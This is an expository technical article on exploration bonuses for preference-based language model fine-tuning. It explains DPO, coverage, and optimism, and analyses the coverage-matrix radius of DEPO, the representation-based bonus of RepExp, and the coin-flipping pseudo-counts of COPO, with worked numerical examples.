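# Exploration bonuses computed from past preference data in preference-based fine-tuning

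## Learning from comparisons and the need to explore

Preference-based fine-tuning is a late stage of language model training in which the model learns from judgements about which of two answers is better. Each data point, called a *comparison*, consists of a prompt, two responses to it, and a label from a person or another model marking the preferred response. *Direct Preference Optimization* (Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues, 2023) points out that such judgements are often easier to collect than answers written by experts.

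A typical preference dataset compares only a handful of responses to each prompt, out of the astronomically large number a model could write. An *exploration bonus* is an extra term in the training objective that favours responses whose quality is still uncertain, in the hope that the model will produce them, receive labels for them and improve. This requires a measure of uncertainty, which two recent methods compute from the comparisons already collected. *Data-dependent Exploration for Online Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Zhang, Tang and colleagues, 2026) introduced DEPO, and *Online Preference Alignment for Language Models via Count-based Exploration* (Bai, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) introduced COPO.

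### The Bradley–Terry model

The language model in training is the *policy*, written π, and π(y|x) is the probability with which it answers prompt x with response y. Most methods in this area assume that every response has a numerical reward r(x, y), which nobody observes directly. The Bradley–Terry model, from 1952, connects the hidden rewards to the visible labels:

P(y₁ beats y₂ | x) = σ( r(x, y₁) − r(x, y₂) ),  where σ(u) = 1 / (1 + e⁻ᵘ)

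The function σ is the sigmoid, an S-shaped curve that turns any number into a probability. This probability depends only on the difference between the two rewards, so adding the same constant to the rewards of all responses to a prompt doesn't change it. The model also can't represent circular preferences, in which A usually beats B, B usually beats C and C usually beats A, though real annotators may well have some.

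When the reward gap is 0, each response wins with probability 0.5. The better response wins with probability 0.73 when the gap is 1 and 0.993 when it is 5. In a thousand comparisons, the weaker response would win about 269 times if the gap is 1 and about 119 times if it is 2, so these gaps are easy to tell apart. It would win about 7 times if the gap is 5 and about 2 times if it is 6, so telling these gaps apart depends on a few rare upsets. Very uneven comparisons therefore provide little information about how much better the winner is.

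Chen, Chen and colleagues (2025) express this as a formula in *Avoiding exp(R_max) scaling in RLHF through Preference-based Exploration*: the error in an estimated reward is roughly the error in the estimated preference probability divided by the slope of the sigmoid. That slope is about 0.197 at a reward gap of 1 and 0.0066 at a gap of 5, so the same error in probability produces an error in reward about thirty times larger at the wider gap. They conclude that if the *sampler*, the model that writes the second response in each new comparison, is weak, the policy's response wins nearly every time even when it is mediocre, and the labels give almost no guidance on how to improve it.

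### From rewards to a loss on the policy

The older recipe fits a separate reward model to the comparisons and then trains the policy by reinforcement learning to maximise

E[ r(x, y) ] − β · KL( π ‖ π_ref )

Here π_ref is the *reference model*, a frozen copy of the model from which training starts. The Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence measures how far the policy's distribution over responses has moved from the reference model's, and β sets how strongly that divergence is penalized. The penalty keeps the policy near the kind of text on which the reward model is accurate, and it helps preserve variety in the responses. If β is small, the policy may move far from the reference model.

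Direct preference optimisation, or DPO, does away with the reward model. Rafailov and colleagues start from the fact that this objective has an exact solution:

π*(y|x) = π_ref(y|x) · exp( r(x, y)/β ) / Z(x)

The normalising factor Z(x) is a sum over every possible response, which no one can compute. But taking logarithms and rearranging gives the reward in terms of the policy, r(x, y) = β log[ π*(y|x) / π_ref(y|x) ] + β log Z(x), and the Bradley–Terry model uses only differences between rewards for the same prompt. The Z(x) terms cancel. What remains is a formula for the probability of each label that contains nothing except the policy and the reference model, and fitting it to the data by maximum likelihood yields the DPO loss:

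L_DPO(π) = − Σ log σ( r̂(x, y⁺) − r̂(x, y⁻) ),  where r̂(x, y) = β log[ π(y|x) / π_ref(y|x) ]

The sum runs over all comparisons, and in each one y⁺ is the preferred response and y⁻ is the rejected one. The *implicit reward* r̂ is positive for responses that are more likely under the policy than under the reference model, and negative for those that are less likely.

At the start of training, the policy equals the reference model, so every implicit reward is zero and each comparison contributes log 2, about 0.69, to the loss. With β = 0.1, creating an implicit reward gap of 1 between two responses requires shifting the odds between them by a factor of e¹⁰, or about 22,000. The probability of a response is the product of the probabilities of its tokens (the word fragments in which a model writes), so spread over a 200-token answer, this is a change of about 5 per cent per token.

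The gradient of the loss weights each comparison by σ( r̂(x, y⁻) − r̂(x, y⁺) ). Pairs that the policy orders wrongly get the most weight. A pair that it already orders correctly with an implicit reward gap of 5 gets a weight of 0.007, so training on that pair hardly changes the policy.

### Fixed datasets and iterative training

Rafailov and colleagues describe a pipeline in which the reference model generates two responses to every prompt, annotators label them, and training begins only when the dataset is complete. They add that in practice one would rather reuse public datasets. The loss does not depend on where the responses came from, so it is easy to alternate between collecting data and training. In each round, the policy generates new pairs, a person or a model labels them, and training resumes on the old and new comparisons together. The *historical data* are all the comparisons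 collected up to a given moment, whether from an existing dataset or from earlier rounds.

Lanchantin, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Bridging Offline and Online Reinforcement Learning for LLMs*, describe DPO as designed for a purely offline setup. They tested how much it gains from newer responses by varying how often the model that generates them receives the latest weights, from never to every update. Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct started with a length-adjusted win rate of 27.3 per cent on the chat benchmark AlpacaEval. DPO on pregenerated responses raised this to 53.2 per cent, and fully online DPO raised it to 83.1. Refreshing the generator only every ten updates gave 81.6, so most of the benefit of online training seems to come from having reasonably recent responses, with very little added by having the newest ones.

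Developers now use both forms, sometimes in the same model. *Apertus 1.5* (Xu, Turki and colleagues, 2026) describes two open models from Swiss public institutions. The team used only online DPO on the smaller model, which has 8 billion parameters. On the 70-billion-parameter model, online DPO alone led to short, brittle responses, so the team first ran offline DPO on a fixed dataset. They also compared the two forms from the same checkpoint of the smaller model, using a test of instructions whose fulfilment a program can check. The score was 80.2 at the start, 80.0 after offline DPO and 86.1 after online DPO. A pool of 24 other models had written the offline responses, so the comparison does not isolate the effect of using fresh data instead of old.

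Collecting new comparisons during training can fail to help if their labels are unreliable. In *CroCo* (2026), a study of preference tuning across languages, DPO on a fixed dataset rose about 0.6 above the baseline and stayed there, while online DPO with the same reward model as labeller stayed within 0.2 of the baseline. *CroCo* attributes this to the policy repeatedly finding and exploiting features that the reward model overrates.

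Because DPO is used in two ways, papers often confusingly combine "offline preference optimisation" and "exploration" in the same method. In such methods, "offline" describes the loss, which needs a table of comparisons but no sampling while it runs. Exploration happens in the outer loop, which collects the next comparisons. DEPO, for example, adds a bonus to a DPO loss over the historical data and collects new labels between updates.

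So a bonus can help gather information only if new comparisons are collected afterwards. On a fixed dataset, it would still push the policy towards responses of uncertain quality, but there would be no new labels to correct bad guesses. Much work on fixed data therefore uses *pessimism* instead, which means scoring uncertain responses lower.

### Coverage and passive exploration

A fixed dataset can mislead training badly when it omits some responses. If a prompt has three possible responses, A, B and C, and the dataset compares only A and B, the DPO loss depends only on the ratio of π(A) to π(B). A policy that gives A, B and C probabilities of 0.74, 0.25 and 0.01 therefore has the same loss as one that gives them 0.074, 0.025 and 0.901, although the second policy usually answers with C, which nobody has judged.

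The missing property is called *coverage*, the extent to which the data include the responses that a policy of interest would give. In *The Importance of Online Data*, Song, Swamy and colleagues (2024) measure it by the ratio π(y|x)/μ(y|x), where π is the policy and μ is the distribution that produced the dataset's responses. If a policy gives a fifth of its probability to a response that μ produces once in ten thousand draws, the ratio is 2,000. Global coverage requires a single bound on this ratio to hold for every possible policy, while local coverage requires a bound only for policies within a given KL divergence of the reference model. Song and colleagues prove that DPO on fixed data needs global coverage to guarantee finding the best policy, and that without it the trained policy can end up at an infinite KL divergence from the reference model. Bai and colleagues consider it impossible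 for existing preference datasets to cover the whole prompt-response space uniformly.

Local coverage is enough for the older recipe, which uses a reward model and reinforcement learning. This result does not support collecting new labels, because the online method that Song and colleagues analyse samples new responses from the policy but gets no new labels. It uses the responses only to compute reward model scores and enforce the KL penalty. This keeps the policy close to what the data cover, but extending that coverage requires labelling the new responses.

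The simplest approach is to label whatever the policy writes. In *Exploratory Preference Optimization*, Xie, Foster and colleagues (2024) call this *passive exploration* because only the randomness of sampling produces anything new. Bai and colleagues note that in the extreme case, a deterministic policy gives the same response every time and so never extends coverage.

Xie and colleagues prove that passive exploration can fail even in a two-armed bandit. A bandit problem offers a fixed set of options, or "arms", each with an unknown average reward. In their example, arm A has a reward of 1 and arm B a reward of ½, but the reference model picks A only with a tiny probability ε. In each round, online DPO draws two arms from the current policy and asks for a label. Both draws are almost always B. Comparing B with itself adds log 2 to the loss whatever the policy is, so the reference model still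 minimises the loss and the next round can start from the same policy. With ε = 0.001, the chance that A never appears in 500 rounds is 37 per cent.

How much this matters in practice depends on β. The proof makes ε shrink exponentially as β falls, and the failure can then last for ½·exp(1/(8β)) rounds. With rewards on the scale of the example, that is about 32 rounds at β = 0.03 and about 134,000 at β = 0.01. The theorem is also a worst case, since it uses a reference model chosen to be unfavorable. It still shows that sampling from the current policy, which helped so much in the experiments of Lanchantin and colleagues, can fail when good responses are very rare under the starting model.

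### Optimism under uncertainty

The standard way to encourage exploration in bandit problems is to favour options whose rewards are less well known. *Statistical Foundations of Reinforcement Learning* (2026) traces the idea to Lai and Robbins in 1985 and writes it as the sum of an arm's estimated reward and the uncertainty of that estimate. The textbook *Introduction to Multi-Armed Bandits* (2019) gives the simplest algorithm of this type, UCB1, which tries every arm once and then always picks the arm with the largest sum. An arm can have a large sum because its average reward is high or because it has been tried only a few times, and either is a good reason to pick it.

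Suppose arm A has averaged 0.60 over 100 pulls and arm B 0.50 over 4 pulls, and take 1/√n as a rough measure of uncertainty after n pulls. (UCB1's term also contains a slowly growing logarithm.) The optimistic values are 0.60 + 0.10 = 0.70 for A and 0.50 + 0.50 = 1.00 for B, so the rule picks B, despite its lower average. If B keeps averaging 0.50, its value falls below 0.70 after 22 more pulls and the rule goes back to A. If the four early pulls were bad luck and B is the better arm, its average climbs and the rule stays with it. Testing B therefore takes at most a couple of dozen pulls of a slightly worse arm, whereas a rule based only on averages might have stayed with A for good.

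Applying this to language models takes some adaptation, because the arms are all possible responses and there are too many to try each one once. The measure of uncertainty therefore has to extend from judged responses to similar ones that nobody has judged. Also, each label only ranks two responses, so the learner is uncertain about the difference between their rewards. The usual construction leaves the DPO loss unchanged and trains the model to maximise −L_DPO(π) + α·G(π), where G is the exploration bonus and α is its weight.

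All of this requires a way to tell which responses are uncertain. A method can estimate uncertainty from the record of past comparisons, as DEPO and COPO do, or from the policy's own probabilities, without a separate record of past judgments.

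## Measuring what past comparisons cover

To estimate uncertainty for responses that nobody has judged, DEPO represents each response as a list of numbers and tracks how the responses in past pairs differed. A new pair counts as uncertain if its responses differ in a way that few earlier pairs did.

### From responses to feature differences

The *feature vector* φ(x, y) is a list of d numbers that a fixed rule computes from prompt x and response y. Zhang and colleagues assume that the hidden reward is a weighted sum of these numbers,

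r(x, y) = θᵀφ(x, y)

where θ is an unknown list of d weights, the same for every prompt. Suppose that the first feature measures how polite a response is and the second how detailed. With θ = (0.5, 2), an extra unit of detail raises the reward four times as much as an extra unit of politeness. Real features rarely have such clear meanings.

The Bradley–Terry model depends only on the gap between two rewards, so a label provides information only about θᵀψ, where

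ψ = φ(x, y₁) − φ(x, y₂)

is the difference between the two feature vectors. As Liu, Shi and Sun (2026), in *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, point out, estimating θ then becomes a logistic regression on these differences, which is the standard statistical model for yes-or-no outcomes. If both responses are equally polite, the first entry of ψ is zero, and the label says nothing about how much politeness is worth.

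Because all prompts share the same weights, labels on one prompt also reduce uncertainty about others. For example, ten comparisons of detailed and brief recipes reduce the uncertainty about whether raters prefer detailed or brief travel advice. This is a large part of the method's appeal, since there are many prompts and few labels. But the generalization fails if raters like detail in recipes but not in travel advice and the features don't distinguish the two.

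### The coverage matrix and the radius

The *coverage matrix* sums up the differences in all past comparisons:

V = λI + Σ ψₛψₛᵀ

The sum runs over the historical data, I is the identity matrix and λ is a small positive number. Each outer product ψψᵀ is a d × d matrix whose entry in row i and column j is ψᵢψⱼ. For any direction u of length 1, uᵀVu equals λ plus the sum of (uᵀψₛ)² over past comparisons. V therefore records how much past pairs differed along each direction.

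The *radius* of a new pair with feature difference ψ is

√(ψᵀV⁻¹ψ)

Taking the inverse of V turns large coverage into a small radius.

Suppose there are two features, λ = 1, and the historical data contain nine comparisons with ψ = (1, 0) and one with ψ = (0, 1). The nine comparisons add 9 to the top left entry of V and the other adds 1 to the bottom right, so V is a diagonal matrix with diagonal entries 10 and 2. Its inverse has diagonal entries 0.1 and 0.5. A new pair that differs by one unit along the first axis has a radius of √0.1 ≈ 0.316, and one that differs by one unit along the second has a radius of √0.5 ≈ 0.707.

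If the next comparison is along the second axis, the second entry of V rises to 3 and the radius there falls to 1/√3 = 0.577. A comparison along the first axis would only lower the radius there from 0.316 to 0.302. One label therefore reduces the radius almost nine times as much on the second axis, which has fewer past comparisons.

| Feature difference of the new pair | Radius with no data | After the ten comparisons | After an eleventh, along the second axis |
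|---|---|---|---|
| (1, 0) | 1.000 | 0.316 | 0.316 |
| (0, 1) | 1.000 | 0.707 | 0.577 |
| (0.707, 0.707) | 1.000 | 0.548 | 0.465 |

The literature calls this bonus elliptical because the weights θ that remain plausible after the ten comparisons form an ellipse around the best estimate. The ellipse is narrow along the first axis, where there is a lot of data, and wide along the second. The possible error in the reward gap θᵀψ depends on how far the ellipse extends in the direction of ψ. This distance is the radius times a constant called the *confidence width*, which depends on how noisy the labels are and how certain the bound should be.

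When all n comparisons lie along one axis, the radius along that axis is 1/√(λ + n), which is close to the 1/√n of the simple bandit rule. Unlike a count, the radius also shrinks when a comparison lies only partly along the axis. For example, if the eleventh pair differs equally in both features, with ψ = (0.707, 0.707), the radius along the second axis falls from 0.707 to 0.635.

The radius is also proportional to the length of ψ, so a pair that is twice as far apart has twice the radius. Two nearly identical responses have a radius close to zero even with no data, because a linear model gives them nearly identical rewards.

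The λI term keeps V invertible. With 512 features and only 300 comparisons, the sum of outer products leaves at least 212 directions uncovered, so it has no inverse on its own. The term also sets the radius of an untested direction, which is 1/√λ for a unit difference. In the example, λ = 0.1 would give radii of 0.331 and 0.953, making the neglected axis's radius much larger than the other. With λ = 10, the radii would be 0.229 and 0.302, and the ten comparisons would have little effect. Zhang and colleagues do not report their value of λ, so it is hard to know how strongly DEPO's radius separated tested from untested directions in practice.

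### Why the matrix uses pairs

The earlier prompt has three responses, A, B and C, and the dataset compares only A and B. Suppose each response has its own feature, so that φ(A) = (1, 0, 0), φ(B) = (0, 1, 0) and φ(C) = (0, 0, 1), and λ is still 1. With no data, every pair has a radius of 1.41. After 100 comparisons of A with B, the radius of that pair is 0.10, while the radius of A and C is 1.23. The radius of A and C never falls below 1.22, however many more times annotators compare A with B.

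One could instead build the matrix from the feature vectors of single responses, which records how often each kind of response has appeared. This can badly underestimate the uncertainty. Suppose there are four responses, and annotators have compared A with B 100 times and C with D 100 times. Each response has appeared 100 times, so a matrix built from single responses gives A and C a radius of only 0.14. But no label connects the first two responses to the last two. C and D might both be much better or much worse than A and B, and the labels would look the same. The matrix built from differences accounts for this missing connection and gives A and C a radius of 1.00.

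### What the labels add, and what the radius ignores

Swapping the winner and the loser turns ψ into −ψ. This leaves the outer product of ψ with itself unchanged, so V is the same whichever response won. A program can therefore calculate the radius of a pair before anyone has labelled it, and use the radius to estimate how informative the label would be.

It also means that the radius does not depend on how the labels turned out. In the example, the radius is 0.316 whether the nine comparisons along the first axis split 9–0 or 5–4, but the reward estimates are very different. The estimated gap is about log(5/4) = 0.22 for a 5–4 split and as large as the regularisation allows for 9–0.

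The Bradley–Terry model allows for split votes, since the lower-reward response sometimes wins, and the confidence width accounts for them. Problems arise when labels are less reliable than the model assumes. Liu and colleagues describe a common extension that gives each annotator a reliability k, so that the probability of preferring y₁ is σ(k · (r(x, y₁) − r(x, y₂))). For evenly matched responses, the information in a label is proportional to k², so an annotator who is half as reliable provides a quarter as much, and one who clicks at random (k = 0) provides none. But a comparison adds the same outer product to V regardless of k, so a random clicker's labels shrink the radius as fast as a careful expert's.

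Systematic errors are harder to deal with, because more data does not remove them. If the labels come from a model that always prefers longer answers, the estimated weights converge to values that reflect that preference. The radius goes to zero, but the error in the reward remains. This matters for DEPO because its main experiments use a reward model as the annotator.

Seeking out unusual comparisons can make such errors worse. *Optimal Design for Active Preference Learning with Biased LLM Judges* (2026) studies a linear reward with a language model as the judge. The judge may appear well calibrated because its errors balance out over an ordinary mix of comparisons, but actively choosing comparisons changes the mix and can upset that balance. The paper therefore argues that the rule for selecting comparisons should account for the judge's likely errors, which the plain radius does not include.

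### Lopsided comparisons

V also gives full weight to comparisons whose outcome was almost certain, even though these say little about the size of a reward gap. Statisticians measure the information in an observation with the *Fisher information*, which for one comparison is

p(1 − p) · ψψᵀ

where p is the probability that the first response wins. The factor p(1 − p) is the slope of the sigmoid, so a comparison at a reward gap of 5 carries less than 3 per cent of the information in an even one. Shen, Sun and Ton (2025), in *Reviving The Classics*, compare it to a chess game between a world champion and a beginner, which reveals little about the strength of either.

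A curvature-weighted matrix includes this factor, which can reverse the ranking of the two axes in the example. This happens if the reward gap was 5 in each of the nine comparisons along the first axis and 0 in the one along the second. Each outer product has weight 4p(1 − p), where the 4 makes an even match count as one comparison. The nine lopsided comparisons then add up to 0.24, so the diagonal entries are 1.24 and 2 instead of 10 and 2. The radius along the first axis rises from 0.316 to 0.898 while the radius along the second stays at 0.707, which makes the first axis the more uncertain one despite its nine comparisons.

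Nine wins out of nine leave little doubt about which end of the first axis is better, even if the size of the gap is unclear. The size matters when a response gains on one axis and loses on the other, because the learner then has to weigh the gain against the loss.

Zhang and colleagues can use the plain matrix because their proof replaces p(1 − p) in every comparison with its smallest possible value under their assumptions. The bound remains valid, but the confidence width is larger. The plain matrix is also easier to maintain because each comparison adds one fixed term to V. A weighted matrix needs an estimate of p for every past pair, and those estimates change whenever the reward estimate does.

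Some evidence suggests that using the weights is worthwhile. Shen and colleagues tested eight rules for choosing which pairs to label when training a reward model. One rule selected the batch with the largest determinant of the plain matrix. A larger determinant means that the ellipse of plausible weights has a smaller volume. Another rule did the same with the weighted matrix, and a variant of that rule also included data from earlier rounds. The other rules included picking the pairs with the most uncertain outcome and picking those with the largest predicted reward gap.

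In each round they drew 500 prompts and formed about 20,000 candidate pairs, from which each rule picked between 125 and 1,000 for labelling. Existing reward models served as annotators. They then measured how well the trained model ranked 500 responses to each test prompt and how good its top choice was. Across three language models and two datasets, on helpfulness and harmlessness, the two weighted rules did best and varied least between runs. Both also improved with smaller batches and more frequent retraining, which is closer to how DEPO works.

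The result does not apply directly to DEPO, since these rules choose pairs from a pool for a reward model, whereas DEPO's bonus changes what the policy generates. DEPO also has some protection against lopsided pairs because, by default, it draws both responses from the current policy, so they are often of similar quality. Still, the experiment suggests that a plain coverage matrix discards useful information and a weighted version of DEPO would be worth testing.

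### Features from hidden states

These measurements depend on where the features come from. At every token, a language model computes one internal vector per layer, called a *hidden state*, and uses the last one to predict the next token. Hidden states contain much of the information the model has computed about the text so far. Liu and colleagues list their sizes for several models, from 768 numbers in the smallest GPT-2 to 12,288 in GPT-3.

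DEPO takes its features from the reference model, a version of Llama-3-8B that developers had already fine-tuned to follow instructions. A program runs the prompt and the response through this frozen model and collects the last-layer hidden state at each of the response's T tokens. It averages them, a step called *mean pooling*, and multiplies the average by a fixed matrix R:

φ(x, y) = R · (1/T) Σ hₜ

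R shortens the vector from 4,096 numbers to 512. It is a *sparse random projection*, an untrained matrix in which most entries are zero and the rest are set at random. This works because random projections roughly preserve lengths and distances. With 512 output dimensions, the squared length of a vector typically changes by about 6 per cent, so responses that were far apart stay far apart. The projection also shrinks the coverage matrix from about 16.8 million entries to 262,000.

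The projection understates novelty once the data cover many directions. Suppose past comparisons have thoroughly tested 400 independent directions of the original space, and a new pair differs in a direction at right angles to all of them. In the original space, with λ = 1, a unit difference in that direction has a radius of 1. The projected space has only 512 dimensions, and the tested directions occupy 400 of them. On average, 78 per cent of the new difference's squared length falls inside the tested part, and its radius drops to about 0.47, which is still clearly larger than the radius of a well-tested direction.

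Zhang and colleagues also subtract from each projected vector the mean over the responses sampled for the same prompt. For the radius of a pair, this has no effect. If μ is the mean for the prompt, then

(φ(x, y₁) − μ) − (φ(x, y₂) − μ) = φ(x, y₁) − φ(x, y₂)

and the mean cancels, just as a constant added to all rewards for a prompt cancels in the Bradley–Terry model. The order of the two steps makes no difference either, because the projection is linear.

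The same cancellation also removes from ψ anything in the features that depends only on the prompt. If a feature vector were the sum of a prompt part and a response part, V would contain no information about the topics of past prompts. A first question about tax law would look as well covered as the thousandth question about cooking, as long as the answers differed in familiar ways. Real hidden states mix the prompt and the response, so some information about the topic survives, but DEPO has no separate measure of how well the data cover the prompts.

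The feature model and the projection both have to stay fixed during training, because V is a sum of outer products from all earlier rounds, and these can only be added together if the coordinates mean the same thing in every round. Taking features from the current policy would require running every past response through the model again and rebuilding V after each update.

### RepExp

Mean pooling followed by a random projection comes from RepExp, which Tuyls, Foster and colleagues developed for mathematics and programming problems (*Representation-Based Exploration for Language Models*, 2026). A program can check the answers to these problems, so there are no preference labels. They wanted to know whether a novelty bonus could help a model find solutions it would rarely write by itself, since there is growing evidence that ordinary reinforcement learning mostly makes a model's existing behaviors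 more frequent.

The first experiments studied selection without any training. A model writes a large pool of responses to one question, usually 6,400, and RepExp picks a small number for checking. It picks the first at random, then repeatedly picks the response whose feature vector h has the largest score hᵀΣ⁻¹h. Here Σ is λI plus the outer products of the feature vectors of the responses already picked, with λ set to 1. The score is the square of a radius, calculated for single responses instead of pairs.

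On four of five tasks, RepExp roughly halved the number of answers that had to be checked to find a correct one, compared with picking at random from Qwen-2.5-14B-Instruct's pool of answers. The gains were largest on hard questions. On the hardest puzzles in Game of 24, where the player combines four numbers to make 24, RepExp made the search about three times as efficient with the model Phi-4.

Weaker models gained little from RepExp or did worse than with random picks. Tuyls and colleagues had expected this, because a weaker model probably has less informative hidden states. RepExp also didn't help when they generated the pool at a high temperature, which makes the choice of each token more random. They suspect that such responses are often incoherent, and incoherent text can be far from everything else in feature space without being any more likely to contain a correct answer.

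Any bonus that rewards unfamiliar features can also reward unfamiliar nonsense. DEPO's radius doesn't prevent this, so the preference labels and the KL penalty inside the DPO loss have to keep the policy away from nonsense.

The experiments also support mean pooling. On Game of 24, averaging the hidden states of all tokens was more than twice as efficient as using only the last token or the one before it. The last token's hidden state can reflect the whole response, but it serves to predict what comes next, which at the end of a response is often just an end-of-text marker. Nobody seems to have published the same comparison for preference data.

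For training, Tuyls and colleagues added the score to the reward in GRPO, a reinforcement learning method that samples a group of responses to each prompt and reinforces those that score above the group's average. They trained Qwen-2.5-7B-Instruct with groups of eight and measured *pass@k*, the share of questions for which at least one of k responses is correct. Plain GRPO raised pass@k for small k but lowered it below the original model's for large k, because the trained model's responses had become less varied. With the bonus, pass@k for large k matched or exceeded the original model's, with small losses for small k.

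On AIME 2024 competition problems, the model trained with RepExp needed 80 attempts to reach the success rate that the GRPO model reached with 256. The GRPO model needed about 5.6 times as many attempts as the RepExp model on the MATH benchmark and 13.4 times as many on GSM8K, a set of grade-school problems. Unlikeliness, a simpler bonus that rewards correct answers with a low probability under the current policy, performed closer to RepExp. On AIME, it was slightly ahead of RepExp up to 64 attempts and behind after that.

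RepExp gave no novelty bonus on questions where all eight responses were wrong, because giving one made the results worse. With no correct response, the bonus could only push the model towards different wrong answers. Preference learning has no such safeguard, because comparing two bad responses still marks one as preferred.

RepExp's training version differs from DEPO in several other ways:

| | RepExp during training | DEPO |
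|---|---|---|
| Vector in the matrix | One response | Difference between two responses |
| Uncertainty measure | hᵀΣ⁻¹h | √(ψᵀV⁻¹ψ), rescaled |
| Data in the matrix | Current responses to the same prompt | All comparisons so far |
| Random projection | New at each step, to 32 or 128 dimensions | Fixed, to 512 dimensions |
| Subtracting the prompt's mean | Changes the result | Cancels |
| Source of feedback | A program that checks answers | Preference labels |

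The most important difference is that RepExp rebuilds its matrix for every batch, while DEPO keeps one matrix for the whole run. RepExp therefore rewards a response for being unlike the others in its group, even if the model wrote the same thing a hundred steps earlier. Rebuilding the matrix also lets RepExp use a new projection at each step, which over time spreads the bonus across more of the original directions. Because DEPO keeps its matrix, it has to keep the same projection too.

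In a small group, the scores can also be nearly equal, so the bonus hardly distinguishes between responses. After the mean is subtracted, the vectors for eight responses span at most seven dimensions. If they are long compared with √λ and point in seven independent directions, each score is close to 7/8. RepExp therefore needs a λ that suits the scale of the hidden states. DEPO's matrix can draw on thousands of comparisons, so its coverage of a direction can grow over time.

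RepExp's results are good evidence that a capable model's hidden states can distinguish different approaches to a problem. They are weaker evidence for DEPO's radius, because they come from tasks with exact answers and from a matrix that includes no past data. *Rubric Curriculum RL* (2026) uses RepExp's method in a setting closer to preference learning, with the score computed in 256 dimensions and added as an optional bonus on tasks that no program can check.

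### What frozen features can miss

The radius reflects only differences that appear in the features. If two responses have the same feature vector, ψ is zero and so is the radius, regardless of the data. This is correct under the linear reward model, where equal features imply equal rewards, but it can be badly wrong with real hidden states.

Suppose two 300-token solutions to a problem are identical except for the last token, which is the right number in one and the wrong number in the other. Averaging divides the difference between the two final hidden states by 300. If that difference has length 1, ψ has length 0.0033, and with λ = 1 the radius can't exceed about 0.0033, even with no past comparisons, although a rater would see the largest possible difference in quality. An early mistake is easier to detect because it also changes the hidden states of the tokens that follow.

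Mean pooling also hides most of the information about length, which raters often have strong views about. A response of 50 tokens and one of 500 can have similar averages. The features may also vary in ways that raters don't care about. Two equally good phrasings could produce a large ψ, and the radius would then favor comparisons that provide little information about quality.

Other designs use more of the network. *Decoupling Exploration from Optimization in RLVR* (2026), for example, trains a small predictor for each layer to reproduce the output of a fixed random network. The predictor's error is used as the novelty score because it tends to be larger for unfamiliar hidden states. This method needs neither a coverage matrix nor a linear reward, but it adds predictors that must be trained alongside the model, and its score is not directly linked to the error of a reward gap, as the radius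 is.

One could also learn the features from the preferences themselves. Shen and colleagues did this in their experiments, taking features from the last hidden layer of a small reward network that they retrained after every round of labels. They ask whether the features that best capture human values differ from those that are best for generating text. If so, the frozen hidden states of a language model are a poor basis for deciding which comparisons to collect. Retrained features could adapt to what raters care about, but each retraining would change the coordinates and require a new coverage matrix.

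## Learned estimates: pseudo-counts and ensembles

A method can train small neural networks on the collected data and use their outputs to measure uncertainty, instead of maintaining a coverage matrix. COPO's network estimates how often similar responses have appeared before. An ensemble is many networks trained to predict the labels, and their disagreement measures uncertainty.

### From the radius to a count

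Like DEPO, Bai and colleagues assume a linear reward and Bradley–Terry labels. To the estimated value of a policy they add the largest error that past comparisons leave possible, which is the confidence width times

‖E[φ(x, y)]‖,  where ‖u‖ = √(uᵀ(Σ + λI)⁻¹u)

The expectation is over prompts and the policy's responses, and Σ is the average of ψψᵀ over the historical data. The norm has the same form as the radius, but it applies to the policy's average feature vector instead of the difference between two responses.

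To simplify this, they consider *one-hot* features, which give every prompt-response pair its own feature, as in the earlier example with A, B and C. If the matrix recorded only how often each response appeared, it would be diagonal, with N + λ as the entry for a response that appeared N times. The norm for that response would then be 1/√(N + λ). Their Lemma 2 extends this to the whole policy:

‖E[φ(x, y)]‖ = E[ 1/√(N(x, y) + λ) ]

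This equation does not generally hold. The left side is the norm of an average and the right side is an average of norms, so even with a diagonal matrix the left side is at most equal to the right. Suppose a policy is equally likely to give any of 100 responses to a prompt, none of which has appeared before, and λ = 1. Each response has a norm of 1, so the right side is 1. The average feature vector has 100 entries of 0.01, so the left side is √(100 × 0.0001) = 0.1.

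The error makes the bonus too large, which is safer for an optimistic method than making it too small. It may also help, because the left side shrinks when a policy spreads its probability over several new responses, while the right side does not. But Bai and colleagues prove their regret bound for the left side, so extending it to the bonus that COPO uses requires a further argument.

Σ isn't diagonal either, because it is built from differences between responses, and the difference between two one-hot vectors has both a 1 and a −1. After 100 comparisons of A with B, with λ = 1, the count formula gives A an uncertainty of 1/√101, or about 0.10. Summing the outer products of the differences gives 0.71, and further comparisons of A with B cannot bring this below 0.707, because they only measure the gap between the two rewards. Σ is also an average instead of a sum, so it contains frequencies,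 which needn't grow as data accumulate.

COPO's bonus is therefore better understood as the standard count bonus from reinforcement learning than as a special case of the radius. Like a matrix built from single responses, it doesn't depend on which pairs of responses annotators have compared.

### Counting with coin flips

Exact counts are of little use for language models, which rarely write the same long response twice. A *pseudo-count* extends counting to similar inputs, so a new response can have a pseudo-count of 50 if the data contain about 50 responses much like it.

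Earlier work on video games derived pseudo-counts from density models, which assign a probability to every input. Lobel, Bagaria and Konidaris (2023) point out in *Flipping Coins to Estimate Pseudocounts for Exploration in Reinforcement Learning* that these models are awkward to use because the probabilities must be normalised, the probability of an input must rise each time it recurs, and the model must train on every occurrence exactly once. Bai and colleagues say that training a density model on prompts and responses would also take a great deal of computation.

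Lobel and colleagues propose a *coin-flipping network* instead. Each time an input occurs, a program draws a random label of +1 or −1, and the network learns to predict the label from the input by minimising the squared error. The best prediction for a repeated input is therefore the average of its labels, which tends to be close to 0 after many draws and far from 0 after only a few, so the size of the output indicates how often the input has occurred.

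For m labels c₁, …, cₘ, the expected square of the average is

E[ ((c₁ + … + cₘ)/m)² ] = m/m² = 1/m

because each label multiplied by itself gives 1, while the product of two different labels averages 0. With four occurrences there are 16 equally likely sequences of flips. The average is 1 or −1 in two of them, ½ or −½ in eight, and 0 in six. Its expected square is 2/16 × 1 + 8/16 × ¼ = ¼, and the square root gives a bonus of ½.

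With four occurrences, a single coin gives a poor estimate because the output would be 0 in six of the 16 possible sequences, which implies an infinite count. Lobel and colleagues therefore use 20 coins per occurrence and average the 20 squared outputs. The estimate of ¼ then has a standard deviation of about 0.07, so the pseudo-count typically falls between 3.1 and 5.5. For a single occurrence, the pseudo-count is exactly 1.

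These figures assume that the network learns the averages perfectly. In practice it also gives similar outputs for similar inputs, so it can estimate counts for responses that never repeat. Lobel and colleagues show that if the network is linear, the expected squared output for an input h is hᵀ(Σhₛhₛᵀ)⁻¹h, where the sum runs over all inputs so far. This is the squared radius without the λI term, for a matrix of single responses. A linear coin-flipping network therefore measures almost the same thing as RepExp's score.

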